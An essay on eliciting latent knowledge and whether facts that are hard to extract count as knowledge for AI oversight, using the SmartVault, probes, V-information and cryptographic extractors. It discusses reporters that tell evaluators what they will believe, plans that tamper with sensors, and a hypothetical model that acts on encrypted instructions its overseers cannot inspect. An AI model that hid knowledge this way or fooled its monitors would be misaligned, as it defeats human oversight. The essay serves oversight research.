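# Whether knowledge that is computationally hard to extract should count as knowledge when overseeing AI

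## The question and four test cases

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means judging whether its actions are acceptable. Its overseers are the people who do this, together with any tools and AI assistants they use. Their job gets harder as systems become more capable, because a capable system may base its actions on facts that its overseers have not noticed or cannot check. Researchers use "latent knowledge" to mean what a system knows but does not report, or makes hard to see in its output.

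A trained neural network is a very long list of numbers and a recipe for computing with them, and it is seldom obvious which facts about the world those numbers encode. Some facts might be stored in a form that nobody outside the network could recover without an impossible amount of computation. Whether overseers should count such facts as things the network knows is a question of definition, but it has practical consequences. A method for extracting everything a network knows would have to extract far more under a broad definition of knowledge than under a narrow one, and under a broad enough definition nobody could build such a method.

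### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, and so trains an AI system to do it. The core of that system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show if the vault took those actions. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system then searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

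The search selects for good videos, but the owner cares about the diamond. A complicated plan may swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it, and the predicted video would look perfect. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a good enough planner may find a way to fool any set of sensors, and partly because the owner would be constantly competing with the vault's own AI.

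Yet the predictor correctly predicted that the video would show the diamond, even though the diamond would be gone. It is hard to see how it could have done so unless its computation somewhere took account of the tampering that produces the picture. This is the intuition behind saying that it knows about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

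The obvious way to get such answers is to attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. People can train it on simple scenes where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes where they are not sure. To show how this may fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities attached. The two nets need not have the same variables. The human's net may have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space.

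This training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond in the thief's bag, and answers "no". The human simulator looks only at the actions and the video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers "yes". On the training scenes people always reach the right answer, so the two reporters behave identically and earn the same score, and the data does not favour the honest one. If people make mistakes in their labels, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it copies those mistakes.

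Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalized this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the training environment as a causal diagram and rename the bad reporter the "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be a person. They prove that if the feedback contains errors that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is fully competent by the training objective will be the evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the feedback is flawless during training but the evaluator would go wrong in some situation outside it, a training strategy that has no preference among competent agents may still produce the simulator. This second theorem shows that such a strategy cannot guarantee success, but it doesn't estimate how often training would fail. It also doesn't rule out strategies that choose among equally competent agents by looking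 inside the model.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas for ELK by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor might work internally, and the builder names the reporter that training ought to find in that case. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training might find instead. The builder can still win the round by showing that the test case is incoherent or that training would find the good reporter, but can't dismiss a coherent test case as unlikely.

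The SmartVault argument above is one round. In another, the builder has a person plan the tampering and then label the scene, since the planner knows things an onlooker would miss. A reporter that imitates the onlooker now gets some answers wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as it can within the human way of thinking, so it checks for every trick a person might have thought of. This reporter makes no mistakes in training but still misses an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

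In a later round, the builder penalises reporters for the amount of computation they use, hoping that the direct translator can look up its answers while the human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning from scratch. The breaker replies that the reasoning needed in training may take little computation. Some reasoning does take a lot. For example, Christiano and colleagues point out that a system that saw an encrypted message would find it prohibitively difficult to work out the original text. But a question about that text could be equally hard for both reporters, in which case it would not help distinguish them.

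The purpose of the game is to find a worst-case guarantee that holds for every model the training process could produce, not only typical ones. Christiano and colleagues want this because they fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. They also require the new training to use about as much computation as ordinary training. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

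To win, the breaker has to show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. For the last condition, the report offers informal criteria and ultimately relies on human judgement. This seems good enough when a diamond has left its pedestal, but less so for facts that take a hard computation to extract. If the breaker may credit the model with knowing everything its data imply, the breaker could win every round by asking about something nobody can compute.

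### Computational hardness

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, *n*. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates this with multiplication and factoring. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about *n*² steps. The fastest known method for finding the prime factors of an *n*-digit number takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2 raised to the cube root of *n*. Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is computationally hard, in the sense used here, if no known method solves it efficiently.

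The line is crude. As Aaronson concedes, a method that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient but be useless. Theorists keep the classification because it has matched practical experience often enough.

Multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product, but the difference is hard to see with small numbers. A person can factor 8,633 by hand by trying the primes in turn, because the 24th prime, 89, divides it (8,633 = 89 × 97). Multiplying two 150-digit primes by the school method takes about 22,500 single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly. Recovering them from the product by trying primes in turn would take more than 10¹⁴⁶ attempts. Better methods are enormously faster, but about 600 people with computers on the internet still needed from September 1993 to April 1994 to factor a single 129-digit number. A 155-digit number was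 factored in 1999. A number needs hundreds of digits to be really hard to factor, so 8,633 is only a stand-in for a number of that size.

Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute on every input, but given its output for a random input, it is hard to find any input that produces that output. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the open problem of whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that the answer is no. When he wrote, most of the cryptography used on the internet relied on the conjectured difficulty of factoring.

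So the claim that a fact is hard to extract from a model depends on an assumption about what algorithms exist. A better factoring method could expose the fact without any change to the model.

### Four models and one number

Let *N* be the product of two large primes, and let the fact in question be its smaller prime factor (89, if *N* is 8,633). *N* completely determines this factor, so finding it takes only computation and no further observation of the world. Suppose also that messages are encrypted using *N*, as in some common forms of encryption, so that a reader who has the factor can decrypt them and other readers, as far as anyone knows, cannot.

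**Model A** stores *N* and never factors it. The locked messages are noise to it.

**Model B** has the factor. Training may have used a huge amount of computation to find it, or a document in the training data may have listed both primes. Model B stores the factor plainly, uses it to decrypt the messages and follows the instructions in them. An overseer who looks in the right place can read the factor too.

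**Model C** also opens the messages and carries out what they ask, but it holds the factor only in a scrambled form. Its later steps can use that form, but no feasible inspection can turn it back into the number. Cryptographers have related tools. Aaronson mentions fully homomorphic encryption, first announced in 2009, which lets a computer do arbitrary calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is readable only to someone with the key. Model C's actions are not encrypted, so it more closely resembles an obfuscated program, which has been rewritten so that it still works but nobody can feasibly understand its inner workings.

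**Model D** stores the factor in encrypted form, and the key is not in the model. The key may arrive in a later input. Until it does, Model D can do no more with the messages than Model A can, and afterwards it behaves like Model B. The key alone gives no information about *N*, so giving Model A the same input would not change what it can do.

| Model | Can the model act on the factor? | Can an overseer feasibly extract it? |
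|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No |
| D, before the key arrives | No | No |
| D, after the key arrives | Yes | Yes, with a copy of the key |

The two columns separate how hard a fact is for the model to use from how hard it is for an outsider to extract. In Model A the factor is hard both to use and to extract, because nobody has an efficient way to compute it from *N*. An extractor is an efficient procedure that recovers a fact from a system, given access to the system. Model C has no known extractor, although it uses the factor every time a message comes in. The opposite is also possible. A network might store the number 89 in a place that none of its later steps read, where an overseer with good tools could find it.

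Knowledge can be hard to extract even when the model is no smarter than its overseer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who writes some text and encrypts it. An onlooker of the same ability would need exponential time to recover the text.

An overseer cannot distinguish Model B from Model C by watching their behaviour, or Model A from Model D before the key arrives. Searching inside the models for the factor finds it only in B. The search therefore comes up empty for both A, which can do nothing with the messages, and C, which is already obeying them.

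Attribution means saying that a system knows or believes a given fact. It can go wrong through over-attribution, which is crediting a system with knowledge it lacks, or under-attribution, which is failing to credit it with knowledge it has.

Some respectable theories imply that Model A knows the factor, although this seems to attribute too much knowledge to it. In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* notes that agents then know everything that follows logically from what they know, and examines four ways to avoid this result. If Model A knows the number 8,633 and the rules of arithmetic, it therefore knows that 89 is a factor. The formal treatment of ELK by Friedl and colleagues has the same feature. They define an honest answer as the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most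 probable, given what the agent observes. They also assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model, and deliberately set aside differences in computing power. Taken literally, this would make any answer from Model A other than 89 dishonest. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes the cases at issue here. Aaronson opens his essay with a passage in which Alan Turing calls it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with the fact.

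Under-attribution is easiest to see in Model B. An overseer who concluded that Model B lacks the factor merely because the model never mentions it would be wrong on almost any account of knowledge. Model C is more contentious. An overseer who attributes to a model only the knowledge that the best available tools can find in it will attribute none to Model C, and may then approve a system that takes instructions nobody else can read. This is under-attribution if a system knows the facts it can use, but not if knowledge depends on extraction.

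The two errors also have different practical consequences, and people dispute which is safer. If overseers wrongly treat Model A as knowing the factor, they will demand an answer that no feasible training could produce, and may reject a harmless model for failing to give it. If they wrongly treat Model C as not knowing, they may pass a model whose actions depend on a fact they have never seen. The verdict on Model D may have to change over time. Until the key arrives, Model D can't use its factor any more than Model A can, but a single input would be enough to turn it into Model B.

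## Knowledge as information the system contains

Under the broadest definition of knowledge, a system knows whatever its state carries information about. The system needs no beliefs, goals or ability to answer questions, so an overseer could apply the definition to any physical object, including a network whose workings nobody understands.

### Mutual information

Information theory makes this definition exact. The entropy of an unknown quantity Y, written H(Y), is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a person would need to ask, on average, to pin down its value. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is how far that number falls when the person learns X:

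I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains after someone has seen X. The mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals H(Y) if X determines Y.

These quantities depend on a probability distribution, so a single fixed number has no mutual information with anything. To apply the definition to the four models, we have to imagine training each of them many times, with a new pair of random primes each time. If the primes have 150 digits, the smaller one has an entropy of about 490 bits.

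In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) began a series of posts looking for a definition of this kind. He wanted to tell what a trained system had learned by examining its insides, since a deceptive system might lie if asked. In one of his examples, a computer inside a shipping container uses a camera to find an object and writes its location into memory. Over many repetitions, with the object in a different place each time, the mutual information between the computer and the location goes up. This happens however the computer encodes the location, which helps anyone who doesn't know the encoding.

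The light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's case. Each photon that hits the case may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond, and over time these changes come to have high mutual information with the object's location. The problem with defining knowledge as mutual information is that the case then seems to know as much as the computer inside it, and a rock orbiting the Earth would know a great deal about human affairs.

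Flint's other counterexample is perfect self-knowledge. An object's mutual information with itself is its entropy. By this measure, a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor learns nothing, and a rock is already a perfect map of itself. This counterexample seems easier to answer, because we could instead measure the mutual information between the computer's memory and its processor, which rises as the diagram is drawn. The earlier computer example is harder to dismiss. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the measure ignores whether anything can access and use the information.

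Some of his readers disagreed. A commenter called duck_master accepted that the rock knows about human affairs, arguing that someone who examined it as a quantum object for long enough could work them out. Someone who could examine it only as an ordinary lump would learn roughly what it is made of and where its largest cracks are, and duck_master said that the rock, described at that level, knows no more than this. When another commenter asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, duck_master replied that an object can still lack knowledge of a fact it has no relationship with. But duck_master also came to distinguish knowledge from actionable knowledge, giving the example of a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, so nobody could act on those records.

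Other readers tried to repair the definition. Chloe Thompson suggested taking the shortest program that produces a fact and measuring how much shorter it gets when it can read the object. She soon withdrew the idea because it confuses a program's length with its running time. For example, a program that tries every prime in turn is only a few lines long, so a factor of *N* has a very short description once *N* is given, even though the program would never finish in practice.

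Another commenter proposed counting the yes-or-no questions that a newcomer with access to the object could answer within a fixed amount of effort. Flint liked this and compared a chemistry textbook, the journal papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the laboratory equipment behind the data. Each would let the newcomer answer more questions than the one before, but with more work. He asked how to define effort, and the exchange did not settle this.

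Another objection is that the computer's case may not carry the information. The photons met many other things on their way, and if we know nothing about those things, the marks the photons leave are too noisy to tell us where the object is. The reader who raised this objection compared it with a one-time pad, a form of encryption that combines a message with a random key of the same length. For a one-bit message M and a key bit K chosen by a fair coin, the encrypted bit is C = M ⊕ K, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. If C is 1, then either M is 1 and K is 0, or M is 0 and K is 1. Both values of K were equally likely, so seeing C doesn't change the odds on M. The mutual information between C and M is therefore zero, and no amount of computation can extract information about M from C alone.

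*N*, by contrast, completely determines its smaller factor, so it carries all 490 bits of information about that factor. Measured by mutual information, someone who sees *N* has all the information and someone who sees C has none, though in practice they are about equally stuck.

Flint's series also describes a problem that no change to the noise can fix. Suppose one computer records everything its camera sees, and another turns the same recording into a working model of the room. The second seems to know more, but it has made no new observations, so its mutual information with the room can't be any higher. A definition that counts the second computer as knowing more has to account for how much computing the reader can do.

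### Limiting the reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure called V-information, which depends on a chosen family V of prediction rules that represents what the reader can compute. The paper starts with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

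Each rule in V looks at X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be right. A rule that was certain and correct loses nothing, and one that gave the right answer a probability of one half loses one bit. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any rule in V can achieve by looking at X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest that any can achieve without looking. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

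I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Xu and colleagues require that the reader be able to ignore X, which ensures that V-information is never negative. V-information equals mutual information when V contains every possible rule, meaning that the reader has unlimited computing power.

Exclusive-or shows how much the reader matters. Let X be two independent fair bits, *a* and *b*, and let Y be *a* ⊕ *b*. Without seeing X, a reader can do no better than predict each value of Y with probability one half, which gives a log loss of one bit. A linear reader multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability, so that a positive total makes Y = 1 the more likely prediction. For example, the total might be 2*a* + 2*b* − 1.

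| *a*, *b* | Right answer | Linear reader's score | Leans the right way by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

This reader's score leans the right way in three cases out of four, but in the fourth it is wrong by as much as it was right in the other three combined. The last column adds up to zero for any weights. A confident wrong score adds more to the loss than an equally confident right score removes, so the reader loses 1.44 bits on average, which is worse than guessing. The best linear reader scores every case zero and loses one bit, the same as without X, so the V-information is 0 bits.

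If the reader can also multiply the two inputs together, it can compute the score 2*a* + 2*b* − 4*ab* − 1, which is 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. Scaling up this score makes the loss as small as we like, so this reader gets 1 bit from the same data. *Entropy from Machine Learning* (2019) describes an experiment with 50 such exclusive-or relationships at once. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, could not capture them. A non-linear method based on decision trees did better, but needed 400 trees or more instead of the usual 100.

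We could also help the linear reader by computing *ab* in advance and storing it next to *a* and *b*. It would then get 1 bit too, though nobody has learned anything new about the world. Mutual information can't increase this way. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, the result of a computation on X can't contain more information about Y than X does, because anyone who has X could do the computation themselves. A limited reader may not be able to, so processing can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, and *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing adds no information but makes the existing information easier to use. Flint's second computer can now count as gaining knowledge when it turns its recording into a model.

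V-information is also asymmetric. For a reader limited to efficient methods, the two primes carry far more V-information about their product *N* than *N* carries about them, because factoring is much harder than multiplying. Such a reader can learn a little about the primes from *N*, such as that the smaller one can't exceed the square root of *N*, but can't learn the rest if factoring is as hard as people believe.

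Some gaps of this kind don't depend on any such assumption. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) considers a reader who can look at only a limited number of memory cells, say nine. To hide one bit from this reader, we could fill nine cells with random bits and a tenth with the exclusive-or of those bits and the secret. All ten cells together determine the secret, but a reader who sees only nine learns nothing about it. The memory would hold the same complete information about the secret if we stored it in a single cell, where one look would be enough.

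V-information is zero when the answer never varies, a weakness that matters for overseers, who usually have one trained model to examine. If *N* is always 8,633, then V includes a rule that outputs 89 whatever the input. That rule already has zero loss, so the model's state can't reduce the loss further, and the V-information is zero even for Model B, which has the factor written down. Researchers who study real networks avoid this problem by giving one model many different inputs and reading its internal state each time.

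### How powerful a probe should be

The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. A researcher labels some inputs with the property of interest, trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations, and tests it on new inputs. Choosing a probe means choosing V. If the probe is too weak, it will miss things the model has represented, and the researcher will attribute too little knowledge to the model. If it is too strong, it may work out the answer itself. For example, a network that stores *a* and *b* may never have computed *a* ⊕ *b*, but a probe that can multiply will compute it from the two stored values.

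In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to detect when this happens. They probed ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Knowing English doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe that does well on this task must have memorized them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

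A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are therefore 26.0 and 4.5, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the network's small lead on the real task may come from its own capacity to learn the task. On a harder grammatical task, predicting which word each word depends on, the same kind of network did slightly better on the random labels than on the real ones. They also found that selectivity can change which layer of a model looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

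Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) give the opposite advice in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that probing is meant to estimate mutual information. Any probe's loss gives a lower bound on it, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the probe found the structure or learned the task. They also object to penalizing memorization, since people learn words partly by memorizing them.

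A result in the same paper makes this position hard to hold. BERT, another language model, almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so in principle the original sentence can be worked out from the activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. The same problem arises with *N*, which contains all the information about its factors before any model processes it.

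Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT with fastText, a simpler method that ignores the surrounding sentence, on parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT did better in only five. In Turkish it appeared to have 0.13 bits less information than fastText, which is impossible for true mutual information if the activations also identify the word. They attribute this to the limited training data, and end by asking researchers to define how easy information is to extract. In a footnote they name the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible exception to their claim that nobody had tried to define this.

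Researchers still use control tasks, but they have since moved towards reporting several properties separately. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a reader must be to extract it. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read well. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) also considers whether the model uses the information, and proves that a probe can succeed on information that doesn't affect what the model does.

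Control tasks are less straightforward than they seemed, because they can make a selective probe look unselective. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that other evidence showed to be the most selective scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it look the least selective. The paper considers the explanation that a model's representations may help a probe even when the labels are random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property being probed. Some recent work designs controls to rule out a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position.

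Probes can also learn the wrong property. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), linear probes can often read exclusive-ors of input features inside trained networks. If one of two features is always 0 in the probe's training examples, the other feature always equals their exclusive-or, so the examples can't distinguish them. They give opposite answers when the first feature is 1. This resembles the two reporters in the SmartVault, which agree on every training scene. The usual ways of training probes provide some protection because they discourage the larger weights needed to read the exclusive-or.

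A better safeguard for oversight is to measure how much a reader gains from the model beyond what it could get from the model's inputs. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops this idea for V-information. For Model A, the baseline is a reader that has only *N*. A weak reader can't factor *N* even with the model, and a reader strong enough to factor it doesn't need the model, so neither gains anything from Model A. Any reader that can read the stored factor but can't factor *N* gains from Model B. Plain mutual information would make the comparison useless, because *N* alone already determines the answer and even Model B could add nothing.

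### Verdicts on the four models

The table below assumes that the models have been trained many times with different primes, and that all four store *N*.

| Model | Mutual information | V-information, efficient reader | V-information, linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| B | Knows | Knows | Depends on how it stores the factor |
| C | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
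| D, before the key arrives | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| D, after the key arrives | Knows | Knows | Probably doesn't know, until it decrypts the factor |

Every model gets full credit for knowledge under mutual information, and so would a slip of paper with *N* written on it. An overseer who used this measure would never attribute too little knowledge to a model, but would attribute too much to Model A.

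Under this definition, how much Model D knows about the factor also depends on the type of encryption, which should not matter because Model D can do nothing with the factor without the key. Suppose Model D had only the encrypted factor and not *N*. If the encryption was a one-time pad, the mutual information would be zero until the key arrived. If it used an ordinary 128-bit key, someone with unlimited computing power could try every key, which would leave at most 128 bits of uncertainty, so the encrypted copy would already carry at least 362 of the 490 bits.

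V-information with an efficient reader seems right about Models A, B and D, including the change in its result for D when the key arrives. But it gives the same results as asking whether an overseer can feasibly extract the factor, so by this measure Model C doesn't know the factor, even though it uses the factor to open every message.

We could try to fix this by choosing V to match what Model C's own later steps can compute, instead of what the overseer's tools can. Those steps recover the contents of the messages, so Model C would count as knowing what the messages say. It might still not count as knowing the factor, because the later steps never write it out.

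## How cryptography defines knowledge by extraction

Cryptographers often need to check whether a stranger holds a secret, so they have had to define what it means for a machine to know something. By their definition, a machine knows a secret if someone with access to the machine could extract it efficiently, so a fact that is too hard to extract does not count as knowledge.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). They contrasted their approach, in which knowledge depends on the computing power available, with the standard logic of knowledge, which ignores limits on computing power. In their sense, a message conveys knowledge if it contains the result of a computation that the receiver could not feasibly have done. A string of random bits conveys no knowledge, because the receiver could have produced one by tossing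 coins. If the receiver has a number *N* that is hard to factor, a message containing its factors conveys a great deal of knowledge, even though the factors provide no new information as measured by mutual information.

They give the example of a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could produce the same conversations at a typewriter, with the same probabilities, calling would be pointless. By this standard, one person can prove a claim to another while revealing essentially nothing except that it is true.

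### The knowledge extractor

In a proof of knowledge, a prover tries to convince a verifier that it has a witness, a piece of information that makes a public claim easy to check. For the claim that *N* is the product of two primes, the smaller factor is a witness. Sending the witness would reveal it to the verifier, so the verifier instead asks questions that only someone with the witness should be able to answer reliably.

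Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, made this precise. Let *x* be the public input, such as *N*, and let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a given prover. The knowledge error, κ, is roughly the probability that the verifier would accept a prover that has no witness. The verifier's test is a proof of knowledge with error κ if there is a single program, the extractor, that works on every prover. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must use its access to the prover to output a witness, in an expected number of steps that is at most

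|*x*|ᶜ / (p − κ)

Here |*x*| is the length of *x* and c is a constant, so the numerator is a polynomial. There must also be some prover that the verifier always accepts.

If κ is 1/2 and the verifier always accepts a prover, the extractor needs at most 2|*x*|ᶜ steps. If the verifier accepts the prover 51% of the time, the limit rises to 100|*x*|ᶜ. If it accepts 50% of the time or less, the definition gives no guarantee about the extractor.

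Bellare and Goldreich give an example with exactly this error. The public input is two networks of dots and lines that differ only in how the dots are labelled, and the witness is a relabelling that turns the first network into the second. The prover sends a randomly relabelled copy of the first network. The verifier picks one of the two originals at random and asks how to turn it into the copy. A prover with no witness can guess which original the verifier will pick and relabel that one, so it passes half the time. A prover that can answer both questions must have the witness, because the two relabellings combine into one that turns the first network into the second. Repeating the test *m* times reduces the error to about κᵐ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

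Earlier definitions required the extractor to work only if the prover's chance of being accepted stayed above 1/nᵏ for some fixed k, where n is the input length. Bellare and Goldreich objected that some provers' chances fall below every such bound on some inputs without ever becoming small enough to ignore. This matters if Alice plans to send Bob a secret once he convinces her that he already knows it. Their own definition drops this threshold and keeps only κ, which can be zero. The extractor must work for any prover whose chance of convincing the verifier is above κ, but it may take longer when that chance is small.

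The extractor's running time also excludes the prover's, so each reply counts as one step, however long the prover took to compute it. Bellare and Goldreich conclude that a machine with unlimited time can know facts that nobody could deduce even in double exponential time. The definition therefore doesn't limit a machine's knowledge to what an overseer could work out alone. Even a machine that factored *N* from scratch every time someone asked would count as knowing the factors.

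Later work tightened the definition but kept extraction as the test. Halevi and Micali (1998), in *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, required a prover's time on the proof to be comparable to the time it would need to extract the knowledge. Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, replaced the limit on the extractor's average running time with a strict limit.

### Rewinding the prover

The Schnorr protocol shows how an extractor can get a secret that the prover never sends. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, describes it as the best-known protocol of its type. The secret is an exponent. In a small example, we take powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, the remainders repeat every 11 steps, so we can do arithmetic on the exponents modulo 11.

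Let the secret be 7. The public number is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13.

1. The prover picks a random value, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 2.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the random value: 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. It sends 6.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁶ equals 8 × 13². Both leave a remainder of 18, so the verifier accepts.

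The answer 6 doesn't reveal the secret, because for each of the 11 possible secrets, some random value would have led to the same answer.

The extractor needs one more answer. It returns the prover to the moment just after it sent 8 and gives it a different challenge, 5. The prover still has the random value 3, so it answers 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the random value:

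secret = (6 − 5) / (2 − 5) = 1 / (−3) = 1/8 = 7 (modulo 11)

The last step holds because 8 × 7 = 56, which is 1 modulo 11.

A prover without the secret can guess the challenge in advance and choose its first message to fit that guess, so it passes one time in 11. It can't prepare answers to two challenges for the same first message, because anyone could then calculate the secret from those answers. The knowledge error is therefore 1/11. Real systems use far larger numbers, because in this example anyone could find the secret by trying all 11 exponents.

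Returning the prover to an earlier point is called rewinding. A verifier can't rewind a stranger on the internet, and cryptographers mostly use rewinding to prove theorems. But someone who holds a model's weights can rewind the model without understanding anything inside it. They can save the model's state, including the source of its random choices, ask a question, then restore the state and ask a different one, as often as they like.

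This restricts what Model C can do. Model C uses a scrambled factor to decrypt messages. If it could also pass a proof of knowledge for the factor, the extractor would recover the factor by rewinding, however well the scrambling worked. With some kinds of encryption, the ability to decrypt would be enough to reveal the factor. Suppose senders encrypt a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by *N*. An overseer picks 10, encrypts it as 100 and gives the result to the model to decrypt. But 100 has four square roots modulo 8,633: 10, 4,084, 4,549 and 8,623. The model's answer can't depend on which of them the overseer picked, because all four encrypt to 100. If it returns 4,549, the overseer subtracts 10 to get 4,539, and the greatest common divisor of 4,539 and 8,633 is 89, a factor of *N*. If the overseer picks the starting number at random, this works about half the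 time.

Model C must therefore use an encryption scheme in which decrypting messages on request doesn't reveal the factor. RSA, which is based on a product of two primes, may be suitable, since nobody has shown how to use the ability to decrypt RSA messages to find the factor.

### Extractors that nobody can find

Rewinding requires interaction with the program. In *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2016) ask what we can extract from a program that produces one output without any interaction.

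With an ordinary one-way function, a program may be able to produce an output without using a matching input. In the example above, a program could output 13 by squaring 6, since 36 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, without using the exponent 7. An extractable one-way function is designed to prevent this. It is still hard to reverse, but for every efficient program that produces one of its outputs, there must be an efficient extractor that finds a matching input. The extractor may use the program's code and receives all the program's inputs, including its random choices.

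One candidate asks for a pair of numbers. Given the bases 2 and 3, the program must raise both to the same power. For the exponent 7 the correct pair is 13 and 2, because 3⁷ = 2,187 leaves a remainder of 2. A program can still get 13 by squaring 6, but it then has no obvious way to find the number that goes with it. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which Damgård proposed in 1992, is that any program that outputs a correct pair has an extractor that finds the exponent. (The assumption concerns numbers far too large for anyone to search through the exponents.)

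This assumption gives no method for building the extractor. Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth, in *Weakly Extractable One-Way Functions*, call such assumptions unsatisfying, partly because nobody can test them in the usual way. To refute one, a critic would have to produce a program and show that no efficient extractor works on it. Bellare and Goldreich's definition is more demanding in this respect because it requires one extractor to work on every prover.

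The existence of an extractor means very little for a single model and a single number, since a program that only prints "89" would count as one. Cryptographers exclude this trick by choosing the function at random after fixing the extractor. Even then, an extractor may exist that nobody could find. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues discuss a version of the definition in which the program and the extractor each come with their own advice, meaning extra information supplied in advance. If the program's advice is obfuscated code, the extractor's advice may be the same code with the obfuscation removed. The definition doesn't require anyone to be able to remove the obfuscation, but an overseer needs an extractor they can run.

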